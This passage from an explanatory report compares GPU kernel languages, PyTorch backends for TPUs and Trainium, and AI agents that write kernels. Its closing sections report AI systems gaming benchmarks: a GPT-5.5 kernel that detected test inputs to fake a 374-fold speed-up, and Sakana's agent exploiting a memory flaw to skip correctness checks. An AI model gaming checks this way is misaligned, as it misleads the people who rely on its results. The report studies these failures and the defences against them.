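Triton also avoids the bug in the earlier `partialSums` kernel, which gave wrong totals on AMD's 64-thread warps. The programmer writes `tl.sum(v)`, and the compiler generates the exchanges between threads for either warp size. The programmer still chooses the block size and how to divide the work among the blocks.

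Triton supported only Nvidia GPUs when OpenAI introduced it. Nvidia, AMD and other companies now maintain backends for it, according to SemiAnalysis. Many people use Triton without knowing it, because PyTorch's compiler generates Triton kernels by default, as maderix notes in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) reports that vLLM and the FlashAttention library both use Triton in core components.

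### Why the same kernel can be slow on another chip

Triton leaves the block size to the programmer, and the best size depends on the chip. For example, a kernel that multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers might compute the output in 128 × 128 blocks, working through the inputs 64 columns or rows at a time. Each piece of an input then takes 128 × 64 × 2 bytes, or 16 KB. If the kernel loads the next piece of each matrix while computing with the current ones, it needs four pieces, or 64 KB, which is all the shared memory available on AMD's MI300X.

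The newer MI355X has 160 KB, enough for squares of 256 by 256, which need 128 KB. With these squares, the kernel would use each number 256 times per read instead of 128. The old version still gives the right answer on the MI355X, but it reads twice as much from main memory as the new version would. The new version would not launch on the MI300X.

Modular, Lattner's company, measured a gap of this kind on the MI355X. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an existing kernel in Modular's language, Mojo, ran at 77% of the speed of AMD's own library. After engineers spent a few hours changing parameters, it ran 3% faster than the library. The figures show how much speed a port can lose through settings alone, though they cover only one matrix size and Modular had an interest in publishing a good result.

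An autotuner automatically finds good settings for a kernel by compiling it with many block sizes and other options, timing each version on the actual chip and keeping the fastest. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) compares an autotuned attention kernel of 1,100 lines of Triton, which runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, with hand-written libraries of 69,197 lines for Nvidia and 52,489 for AMD. The libraries support more variants of attention, so the line counts overstate Triton's advantage, but 1,100 lines are still far easier to maintain.

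*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) takes the same approach further. A generic Triton kernel initially reached only 19.7% of the best available speed, and changes to the algorithm, autotuning and better integration with vLLM raised that to 105.9%. Triton can therefore match hand-written code on one of the most important AI kernels, but only after a good deal of expert work.

The start-up Luminal has built a compiler around this kind of search. The compiler tries different ways of running a neural network on the target chip, times each one and saves the fastest (Wheatley, 2026, *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup*). Luminal combines the compiler with a cloud service for running customers' models. Its $23 million funding round was about 70 times what the UXL Foundation might collect in annual membership fees.

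### Where Triton falls behind

Autotuning helps less when a new chip needs the program to be organised differently. Nvidia's Hopper generation can copy data into shared memory while threads do other work, and a fast kernel has to be designed around that. In *What about Triton and Python eDSLs?* (2025), Lattner writes that Triton code tuned for the older A100 often performs poorly on Hopper's H100 for this reason, and that Triton commonly performs about 20% worse than CUDA on the H100. Lattner was selling a competing language, and the attention kernel above is a clear exception.

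OpenAI's own practice partly supports his argument. At an AMD event in July 2026, Tillet said Triton was still a powerful tool for research, where engineers need to try ideas quickly. According to AMD, OpenAI has developed a second language, Gluon, for running finished models, where speed matters more. Gluon gives programmers more control over the hardware, so they have to know more about it.

Other companies have made similar additions. Meta's TLX adds lower-level controls to Triton, and *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) explains that the best way to write a kernel depends on the GPU, the shape of the data and the workload. AMD has its own kernel language, FlyDSL. *Accelerating PyTorch on AMD GPUs with FlyDSL* (Simpson, 2026) reports that PyTorch users can now call FlyDSL kernels on MI350-series GPUs through the usual operations. OpenCL's vendors added extensions for much the same reason, but PyTorch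 mostly hides the new kernel languages, so fewer developers have to deal with them.

Triton has had more trouble on AMD's GPUs. *HipKittens* (2025), which presents building blocks for fast AMD kernels, found that Triton's compiler managed registers poorly and often missed the best instructions for reading memory. As of September 2025, Triton didn't use one of AMD's faster kinds of memory access by default. Kernels from PyTorch's compiler could be competitive when memory limited their speed, and SYCL programs often are in that case too. But the fastest kernels in AMD's library were written in AMD's assembly language, which no other company's chips can run.

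*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's results from moving large training jobs to AMD. It compares a direct port of Meta's recommendation models with a version redesigned for AMD's MI350X, which has 1.6 times the memory of Nvidia's B200. The redesigned version trained up to 1.5 times as fast as the port. Meta changed the models as well as the kernels, and a shared language can't make those model changes automatically.

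Lattner expected Triton to do even worse on chips that aren't GPUs. Meta's experience with MTIA, an accelerator it designed for its own use, is more encouraging. In *Triton for MTIA* (2026), 11 of 16 GPU kernels ran directly and were fast enough for their purpose. Some kernels relied on behaviour that works on GPUs but that Triton doesn't guarantee. Engineers fixed them with small changes, and the new versions still ran on GPUs. For the most complex kernels, they thought separate versions for each chip could be justified. "Fast enough" is a lower standard than close to full speed, but it is sufficient for many of a model's less important kernels.

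For some chips, customers still pay specialists to tune their models. Palazzolo reports in *The Startup Helping OpenAI Optimize Its AI For Cerebras Chips* that OpenAI hired the start-up Gimlet Labs to do this for chips made by Cerebras.

### TileLang, Helion and Mojo

Several newer languages divide the work between programmer and compiler differently. TileLang, started by researchers at Peking University, also works on blocks of data, but programmers can specify which blocks go in shared memory and which in registers. The compiler still handles the threads. TileLang began on GPUs, and *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) reports that it now supports Huawei's Ascend chips.

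Helion, which began at Meta, leaves more to the compiler than Triton does. Programmers write something close to ordinary PyTorch, and an autotuner chooses the block sizes and much of the kernel's structure. Helion first produced only Triton code, but it can now also produce code in CuTeDSL (Nvidia's lower-level Python language) and Pallas (Google's kernel language for TPUs).

PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports that one Helion attention kernel beat FlashAttention-4 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and a hand-written kernel from Google's Tokamax library on TPUs. GPUs and TPUs have very different designs, so this is some of the best evidence yet that one source program can run fast on both. But the result covers only one kernel, and the foundation doesn't give the margins. Helion also relies on languages that Nvidia and Google control, so either company could make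 the next version of its language harder to support.

Mojo is a general-purpose language with Python-like syntax for CPUs and accelerators. Modular also sells MAX, a system for running AI models that uses kernels written in Mojo. A 2025 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory found Mojo broadly competitive with CUDA and AMD's HIP when memory limited the speed, but slower on some calculations limited by arithmetic. Modular reported that two engineers took two weeks to make MAX up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's version of vLLM on the MI355X. This comparison measures the whole serving system, so it is weak evidence about Mojo as a language.

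| Language | Who controls it | Licence | Main accelerators | Use in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | OpenAI | MIT | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, Meta's MTIA | PyTorch's compiler, vLLM, Meta |
| TileLang | An open-source project with academic origins | MIT | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Huawei Ascend | DeepSeek |
| Helion | The PyTorch Foundation, with most of the early work from Meta | BSD | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPU | General release in 2026 |
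| Mojo | Qualcomm, through Modular | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs, TPU, Trainium, Qualcomm accelerators | Modular's cloud service, whose customers include MiniMax |

All four licences let companies use, change and sell the software, so the main difference is who decides what goes into the next version.

### Trading one owner for another

A developer who moves from CUDA to Triton depends on OpenAI's language instead of Nvidia's. Lattner objected in 2025 that OpenAI competed with other AI laboratories that used Triton, and that it had little reason to support chips it didn't buy.

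OpenAI's interests have changed since then. It now has contracts for chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it can earn AMD shares by buying AMD's GPUs. This gives it a strong reason to improve Triton on AMD's chips, but not on Intel's or a start-up's. It also has its own chip for running models, Jalapeño. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports the chip's first test results. OpenAI is hardly neutral, but it designed Jalapeño for its own models and doesn't sell chips, so Triton still passes the test that no chip seller should control the interface.

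In mid-2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was considering releasing software for running AI on several companies' chips. According to DigitalToday's account, OpenAI's head of computing, Sachin Katti, called it an "agentic optimization capability", in which AI would generate optimised code for each kind of chip. Such a system might well write Triton code, but nothing in the account connects it to Triton.

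Mojo's position has changed even more. In April 2025 Lattner called chip companies "structurally incapable" of treating a software ecosystem as a product in its own right. Fifteen months later Qualcomm, a chip company, bought Modular. Qualcomm (2026) promised to continue Modular's support for many kinds of hardware, and *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* gives the price. Qualcomm also pays $20,000 a year to be a steering member of the UXL Foundation. The difference between the two amounts suggests that it values owning a platform far more than belonging to a consortium.

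Modular's licences have become more open at the same time. The company previously required a special agreement to use more than eight non-Nvidia accelerators in production, according to *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*, a question on its forum. In August, Modular announced the end of such restrictions in *ModCon 2026* (2026). It released Mojo's compiler under the Apache 2.0 licence the same day, according to its *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* A month later, it began accepting outside contributions to the compiler, as Linuxiac reported in *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026).

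An open licence limits what an owner can do. If Qualcomm neglected AMD's chips, AMD could copy Mojo's compiler and develop its own version, known as a fork. Nobody can do that with Nvidia's compiler. But a fork needs its own engineers, and if each chip company made one, developers would again face several incompatible languages.

Modular treats MAX differently. In October it published all of MAX's source code and allowed free commercial use, but the parts it released that month aren't open source. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* says the company designed the licence with fragmentation in mind, because a common platform is harder to achieve if every chip has its own incompatible version. That is a fair point, but the licence leaves more power with a company that now belongs to a chip seller. Modular also plans an alliance of developers and hardware companies, and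 how much power the members get will matter more than how many join.

A foundation offers another kind of protection. The PyTorch Foundation hosts six projects, including Helion but not Triton, so Meta can't simply close Helion or sell it to a chip company. But a foundation doesn't employ most of the engineers who work on its projects, and Lattner learned from MLIR that influence over contributors was "no match for the paycheck from an employer". For a small chip company, being shut out of a foundation's project is a smaller risk than finding that nobody has time to review its code.

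A consortium could let anyone change the code and still reduce the risk of incompatible forks by reserving the language's name for versions that pass conformance tests, as Khronos does with OpenCL. It would have to decide whether to test speed as well, which Khronos avoided.

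## Making PyTorch the common interface

Most AI developers write in PyTorch and never work directly with kernels, so chip companies can serve them without agreeing on a kernel language. These developers need PyTorch's own commands to work on every chip. Each company can supply a backend for those commands using whatever compiler and kernel language it chooses. Schultz (2026) reports in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* that 85% of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch.

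Google and Amazon took this route in October 2026. Amazon announced TorchNeuron, a PyTorch backend for Trainium, on October 19. The next day, during a PyTorch conference in San Jose, Amazon published the code and Google released TorchTPU, a backend for its TPUs.

### An empty slot for new chips

PyTorch's dispatcher works like a table with a row for each operation and a column for each kind of device. Every tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers) carries a record of the device that holds it, and the dispatcher uses that record to choose the column.

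PyTorch has built-in support for Nvidia's GPUs and several other devices, and it reserves a slot called PrivateUse1 for other hardware. A chip company writes the functions for that slot, names the device and distributes the result as a separate package. Google and Amazon use this slot and keep their code outside PyTorch's main repository, so they can release new versions without a committee's approval.

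Van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, a set of slides from Meta and Google, set a goal for moving a training script from several GPUs to several TPUs. The developer should have to change only three lines:

```
dist.init_process_group(backend="tpu")   # was "nccl"
device = torch.device("tpu", rank)       # was "cuda"
torch.tpu.set_device(device)             # was torch.cuda.set_device(device)
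```

The first line selects the software that passes data between chips, and the others select the chip. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) explains that code written for `torch.accelerator`, PyTorch's interface for whatever accelerator the machine has, runs on Trainium without any changes.

### From Python to machine code

PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, in which it sends each operation to the chip as soon as Python reaches it. Developers like this because they can print any intermediate result. But eager mode suits TPUs and Trainium poorly, because their compilers work best when they process many operations together.

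The expression `torch.relu(2 * x + 1)` doubles each number in `x`, adds one and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose `x` holds 100 million 16-bit numbers, or 200 MB. In eager mode, the chip runs a separate kernel for each of the three steps. Each kernel reads 200 MB from main memory and writes 200 MB back, so the three together move 1.2 GB. A fused kernel that does all three steps reads `x` once and writes the answer once, so it moves only 400 MB. Because the arithmetic takes little time compared with moving the data, the fused kernel could be about three times as fast.

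PyTorch's other mode, `torch.compile`, finds such savings by looking at more of the program first. AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* describes the stages. TorchDynamo reads the Python bytecode and collects the PyTorch operations into a graph. For training, AOT Autograd then produces separate graphs for the forward and backward passes. If TorchDynamo reaches code it can't capture, such as a branch that depends on a calculated value, it ends the graph and starts another. The result is still correct, but the compiler can't combine operations across the break.

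On a GPU, PyTorch would next generate Triton kernels. Google and Amazon bypass Triton and translate the graphs into StableHLO, an intermediate representation in which one operation can multiply whole matrices. Van Greunen and colleagues count about 110 operations in StableHLO and about 300 in ATen, PyTorch's own operator library. Google's compiler, XLA, then fuses operations and produces machine code for the TPU. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchTPU* that Google chose XLA partly because it could already overlap calculation with communication between chips. Amazon's own compiler does the equivalent job for Trainium.

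StableHLO and XLA belong to OpenXLA, an open-source project that Google started with other companies, including Amazon, AMD, Intel, Meta and Nvidia. StableHLO is an MLIR dialect. MLIR's users have mostly not shared their dialects, so it is an achievement that Google and Amazon, which design competing chips, both use this one. But they could share more. Google wrote its own translator from PyTorch to StableHLO, while Amazon keeps a copy of one from another open-source project, so both companies maintain code for nearly the same step.

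### Google's second attempt

Google had offered PyTorch on TPUs since 2020 through a package called PyTorch/XLA. If a program calculated `b = torch.cos(a)` and then `c = torch.sin(b)`, ordinary PyTorch ran each line immediately, while PyTorch/XLA recorded both and waited until the program needed a result, then compiled and ran everything it had recorded. In a training loop, developers had to add a call to mark the end of each step.

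*Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that developers using PyTorch/XLA had to alter their source code and wait through very long compilations, and that support for PyTorch's newer tools for training on many chips came late. It also reports that PyTorch/XLA lacked eager mode, although PyTorch's update on version 2.4 had introduced an experimental one.

PyTorch/XLA also required every process in a large job to run the same code. PyTorch users often break that rule without thinking, for example by having one process write the log. TorchTPU allows such differences, but if two processes fuse the same exchange of data with different calculations, each can end up waiting forever for the other. TorchTPU therefore compiles each exchange separately, which prevents some fusion.

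Google began TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and took about 16 months to release it publicly. Google had long used its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX, on TPUs, so PyTorch support mattered mainly to outside customers. Meta is one of the largest buyers of accelerators and gains from any new supplier whose chips its engineers can use easily.

TorchTPU has three eager modes. Debug mode waits for each operation to finish before sending the next, which is slow but shows exactly where a program failed. Strict mode also sends operations one at a time, but the CPU carries on while the TPU works, as it does with a GPU. Fused mode holds operations back briefly and combines them into larger chunks. Basile and colleagues report that it is consistently 50% to more than 100% faster than strict mode. Van Greunen and colleagues give times in seconds per step, including for `torch.compile`:

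| Test, April 2026 | Debug | Strict | Fused | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training, 1 TPU | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass, 1 TPU | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 1 TPU | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 8 TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

In these tests the gain from fusion ranges from 43% to 121%, so "consistently" is a slight exaggeration. Compiling the smallest model makes it another six times faster, which suggests that eager mode is for developing a model and `torch.compile` is for running it at scale. The table compares TPU results only with other TPU results.

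Google also tested how many existing models would run. In April, 2,968 of 4,315 models downloaded from the sharing site Hugging Face ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 used operations that TorchTPU didn't yet support, and 19 ran into bugs. The remaining 1,039 failed because of problems with scripts, systems or the models. Excluding those, 91% of the models ran. By October, according to *Introducing TorchTPU*, Google had validated the 5,000 most downloaded models and supported about 450 operations.

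Van Greunen and colleagues report that increasing the number of TPUs from 8 to 256 raised training speed from 0.68 to 21.54 batches a second. That is 31.7 times the speed with 32 times the chips, or 99% of perfect scaling. But a single TPU can train the model they used, so this was a much easier test than training a frontier model. Good scaling also doesn't show how much of each chip's potential speed the software reaches.

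### Removing Nvidia from PyTorch's habits

TorchNeuron supports eager mode and `torch.compile` in much the same way. Its version of fused eager mode is off by default. When an operation has no Trainium version, eager mode runs it on the CPU and prints a warning, so the program works but may be very slow. Under `torch.compile`, compilation normally stops if Amazon's compiler can't translate an operation.

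AWS also documents that TorchNeuron processes 64-bit floating-point numbers as 32-bit ones. Most AI models don't need the extra precision, but many scientific simulations do. For those simulations, replacing `.to('cuda')` with `.to('neuron')` isn't safe, even if the code runs without crashing.

Even when another company's chip has a working backend, other parts of PyTorch still refer to Nvidia's software. Intel has complained that PyTorch's tests and examples often name a device such as `"cuda"` or a communication library such as `"nccl"`. So other chip companies have to maintain modified copies of the tests or add their own. Schultz reports that Amazon is contributing changes to PyTorch to remove code that ties it to particular chips.

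This work helps every company with a backend, so the free-rider model predicts that companies will do too little of it. Amazon can justify the expense because it has so much to gain. According to Schultz's article, Amazon's custom-chip business is now bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, though that includes chips other than Trainium.

### Who controls PyTorch

Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2022. The founding members were AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, each with a seat on the governing board. The board deals with money and promotion. Technical decisions are made by maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals, although most work for large companies.

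Nvidia never joined the UXL Foundation, but it had good reasons to join the PyTorch Foundation. PyTorch complements its GPUs, and Nvidia's backend is the best developed. Refusing to join also wouldn't have kept competitors out, because anyone can use PrivateUse1 to add a backend.

PyTorch meets the condition that no single chip seller should control the interface, and does so better than HIP or oneAPI. Meta still has more influence than the PyTorch Foundation's structure suggests because it employs many of PyTorch's engineers. Meta designs chips for its own use but buys far more, so its interests are closer to a customer's than a seller's.

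The PyTorch Foundation says that since April 2025 it has also taken in projects other than PyTorch, including vLLM and the training tools DeepSpeed and Ray. Its newer members include chip companies and software companies, such as the e-commerce company Shopify, which joined in July 2026.

### Models designed for Nvidia's GPUs

A model can run correctly on a TPU even if its dimensions don't suit the hardware. Language models use attention to relate each word to the others, and they divide this work among many heads. Each head compares lists of numbers, and the length of these lists, called the head dimension, is often 64 or 128. Google's current TPU, Ironwood, multiplies matrices in a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so these smaller dimensions can leave part of the grid unused and filled with zeros.

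Ibarra, Quilici and Shan calculate in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that a head dimension of 128 limits the attention multiplications to 50% of the grid's capacity, and 64 limits them to 25%. Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* gives a similar warning. Nvidia's matrix units work on smaller pieces, so its GPUs lose almost no capacity at a dimension of 64, which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses.

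The whole model slows down less, since attention is only part of the work. Suppose these multiplications would take 20% of the running time if they filled the grid. If they use only a quarter of its capacity, they take four times as long, and the total running time rises from 100 to 80 + 80 = 160. With a dimension of 128, it rises to 120. Kernels that pack the data differently can recover some of the loss.

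A company designing a new model can choose a head dimension of 256 at the start, but a developer who downloads a finished model generally can't change its head dimension without retraining it. PyTorch can let the same code run on different chips, but it doesn't remove this constraint. Existing models therefore favour Nvidia, as existing CUDA code does.

Variable input sizes cause another problem. PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the TorchNeuron release, says that `torch.compile` on Trainium requires fixed shapes and recompiles for each new shape. Amazon and Hugging Face therefore advise developers to pad their inputs. If a program pads a prompt of 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,048, 46% of the positions are padding. Google has faced the same problem with TPUs and has been working on compiling once for a range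 of sizes.

Each chip still needs its own kernels to reach top speed. Experts write the most important ones by hand, in Pallas for TPUs and in Amazon's NKI for Trainium. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning TorchTPU's first large model for serving. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) notes that the speech company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning. Amazon's phrase "no rewrite" is much more accurate for the initial port than for the tuning that follows.

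Every chip seller has to repeat this work for its own hardware. Google and Amazon can afford it, but even they leave some customers without support. Amazon's TorchNeuron supports Trainium2 and Trainium3 but not the first Trainium or the older Inferentia2 chips.

### A common layer for serving models

Companies that only run finished models can work at an even higher level. vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that take requests from many users, group them so that the chip can process them together, and store the results of calculations on earlier text for reuse. A customer's program sends text to the server and gets text back, so it doesn't have to be written for a particular chip.

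The choice of backend affects how much code the maintainers of these servers have to rewrite. vLLM's first TPU version used PyTorch/XLA. The second translated PyTorch models into JAX, and SGLang's TPU version was a separate engine written for JAX. Each time, engineers had to rebuild features that already worked on GPUs. With TorchTPU, both projects can reuse most of their ordinary code for models and scheduling. Existing TPU kernels can also move to TorchTPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, so Google doesn't have to rewrite them from scratch.

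This could shorten the wait for new models. Ibarra and colleagues write that the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang focus on getting new models to run on Nvidia's GPUs from the day of release, with passable support for AMD's. They think the maintainers may soon add TPUs. A chip that can't run each new open model until three weeks after release, however cheap, is a poor substitute for a company that always wants the latest one.

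AWS (2026) argues for plugins with standard interfaces, so that a new chip doesn't require a separate version of the inference server. Amazon's vLLM plugin for Trainium works this way and calls `torch.compile` when the server starts. vLLM, like PyTorch itself, belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, so no chip company owns it. SGLang, another inference server, is part of PyTorch's wider ecosystem, but the foundation doesn't host it.

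### Speed and cost against Nvidia

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first outside test of Ironwood's speed with TorchTPU. Ibarra and colleagues used vLLM to serve Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model, with 8-bit numbers on all the chips. The requests had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The report gives speeds and relative costs, from which one can work out the hourly cost of each chip:

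| | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Implied cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 20 per second for each user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

At the slower setting, Ironwood delivers 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. It is only 5% faster, so nearly all of that advantage comes from its lower price. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the same figures imply that an Ironwood chip produces about 14% fewer tokens than a B200, but each token still costs 18% less. Nvidia could match that cost per token by reducing the B200's hourly cost by 18%, and its gross margin of about 75% leaves it room to do so.

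Users also wait longer for a response to start on Ironwood. At the slower setting, the first token takes 5.41 seconds on average, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300. That delay is acceptable for an overnight job that summarises documents, but many chatbot users would notice it.

The test also left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Its chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't do natively, and Nvidia keeps the lead when customers accept the resulting loss of quality. Nvidia's GB300 systems, which connect 72 GPUs in one rack, had about a 30% advantage per dollar over part of the range when they used one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers. TorchTPU's version of that technique wasn't ready.

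The hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates for a very large company that buys its chips, so they are a poor guide to what a small company would pay to rent them. Google also chose the model, and its engineers tuned the software for it. SemiAnalysis is helping to improve that software. The result is still important because it shows that a model served through PyTorch on a TPU can compete with Nvidia on cost. Showing whether buyers can choose freely between TPUs and Nvidia's chips would require tests on a dozen models that nobody had tuned in advance.

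### Who is buying

Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for TPUs. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that it is buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000 through Google's cloud, mainly for training. According to Google's April slides, customers' use of cloud TPUs, measured in chip-hours, had grown eightfold in a year.

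Buyers as large as Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for their own ports. Anthropic made its commitment a year before TorchTPU became public, so the new backend can't be the reason for it. OpenAI also signed its contracts with Amazon, AMD and Cerebras before TorchNeuron's public release.

PyTorch backends should matter more to smaller customers. *Introducing TorchTPU* mentions production use only by "some of the largest Google Cloud customers", without naming them. Amazon's early users are more varied. Schultz writes that Cartesia, a voice AI developer, ran its usual software on Trainium with minimal changes. The Lieber Institute, which studies brain disorders, is exploring whether AI models on Trainium can speed up or replace some of its expensive molecular simulations.

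The Lieber Institute is more like the university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs than any buyer of a million TPUs is. It can now try a different chip without paying for a full port. But if it tunes its models for Trainium with NKI kernels, it will have to write new kernels before moving to Google. TorchNeuron also runs only on machines in Amazon's cloud.

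## AI systems that write and port kernels

Until recently, only a few experts could write fast kernels for a new chip. AI systems now do much of this work. They take code that already runs, rewrite it many times and keep the version that runs fastest on the new chip. If this became cheap and reliable, a company could switch away from Nvidia without needing a common programming language, a copy of CUDA's interface or anyone else's agreement.

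### From a slow kernel to a fast one

AMD's *GEAK V3* describes the company's open-source system for this job. It uses agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. The user names a kernel, and GEAK finds its files and tests, or writes tests if there are none. Before changing any code, it locks the tests and timing method and times the original kernel. A profiler shows where the kernel loses time, for example by waiting for memory. GEAK then plans several changes and gives each to a separate agent with its own copy of the code. The agents edit the kernel, check its output and time it. The fastest version that passes the tests becomes the starting point for the next round.

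An autotuner tries only the settings that a programmer has listed, whereas an agent can change the method. One of AMD's examples is a Triton kernel that multiplies matrices and stores some numbers in four bits. Each group of numbers shares a scale, which the original code calculated with a logarithm:

```
scale = tl.log2(amax).floor() - 2            # original
scale = ((amax_int >> 23) & 0xFF) - 129      # GEAK's version
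```

`amax` is the largest number in the group, and `amax_int` is the same 32 bits read as an integer. If the number is 6, its base-2 logarithm is about 2.58, which rounds down to 2, so the first line gives 0. The chip stores 6 as 1.5 × 2² and records the exponent as 2 + 127, or 129. The second line extracts this exponent and subtracts 129, which also gives 0 without computing a logarithm. With two other changes, this made the kernel 1.95 times as fast on average. An expert would know the trick but would need time to apply it.

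### KernelBench scores in 2025 and 2026

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, introduced the standard test of this skill. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole models. For each task, an AI model has to write a faster replacement. The score is

*fast*ₚ = (tasks with correct answers and a speed-up greater than *p*) ÷ (all tasks)

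where the speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the new kernel's. Suppose a model attempts four tasks. Three of its kernels are correct and run at 3, 1.2 and 0.8 times PyTorch's speed, and the fourth gives wrong answers. Then *fast*₀ is 75%, *fast*₁ is 50% and *fast*₂ is 25%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested newer models in May 2026. These are the *fast*₁ scores of two leading models from each study:

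| Model and date | Single operations | Sequences | Whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, early 2025 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1, early 2025 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | 47% | 63% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 52% | 65% | 32% |

The newer models had five attempts at each task instead of one, but they were also measured against a faster version of PyTorch and faced stricter checks. The models in the table could not revise their work in either study. When Ouyang and colleagues allowed revisions guided by error messages and profiler data, the score on sequences rose from 36% to 72%. Revision with feedback can therefore improve results as much as a better model can.

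Systems built around the loop have since done better. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists one, STARK, that beat ordinary PyTorch on every sequence task. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a megakernel, a single kernel that does the work of many, for a related benchmark, KernelBench-Mega. It ran at 18.71 times the speed of an optimised PyTorch version on an Nvidia GPU. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times and GPT-5.5 4.34 times. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the scores come from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

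### Why speed is hard to measure

A system that searches for the highest score will also find ways to exploit mistakes in the scoring. One KernelBench task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equalled the input. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the test and was scored as a 374-fold speed-up.

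The original benchmark also understated PyTorch's speed because it left TF32 off. This mode, which users can turn on with one line of code, multiplies 32-bit numbers on Nvidia's Tensor Cores with slightly less precision. A supposedly new kernel could appear much faster than PyTorch by calling the same Nvidia library, cuBLAS, with TF32 on.

Zhang and colleagues made the PyTorch baseline faster by turning on TF32, and repeated the correctness tests with inputs three times as large, a hundredth as large and negative. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The faster baseline caused nearly all of the fall on sequences of operations. On single operations, the extra tests also contributed, cutting the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed.

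An average speedup of 0.88 understates the value of these kernels, because an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new one is slower. GPT-5.5's kernels would still speed up about 65% of the sequence tasks. This works only if the measurements are right, because a process that keeps the highest-scoring kernel will select a fake 374x speedup over a real 1.2x speedup.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system, and reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slow. Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise if the program calculates the right answer, frees the memory holding it, and then gives that memory to the new kernel for its output.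 A kernel that does nothing then passes the check because the right answer is still there.

Sakana revised its work, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists the new version, whose title refers to "robust" benchmarking. In *LLM4LLM*'s comparison, the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels average 1.36 times PyTorch's speed on sequences, and 82% of the tasks have a correct solution.

Benchmark designers now use several defences. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds more varied random inputs and a guideline for spotting physically impossible speeds. For example, Nvidia's H200 can move about 4.8 TB a second to and from its main memory. A ReLU kernel for 100 million 16-bit numbers has to move 400 MB, which takes at least 83 microseconds, so a kernel that finishes sooner has skipped some of the work.

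Another defence is to keep the agent away from the measurements. An agent that can edit the tests can make a wrong kernel pass, and one that builds its own test program may time the old kernel by mistake. Timing can also go wrong because the CPU continues as soon as it has launched a kernel, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU measures only the launch. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark for coding agents, the agent changes the kernel and the benchmark's own software does all the measuring.

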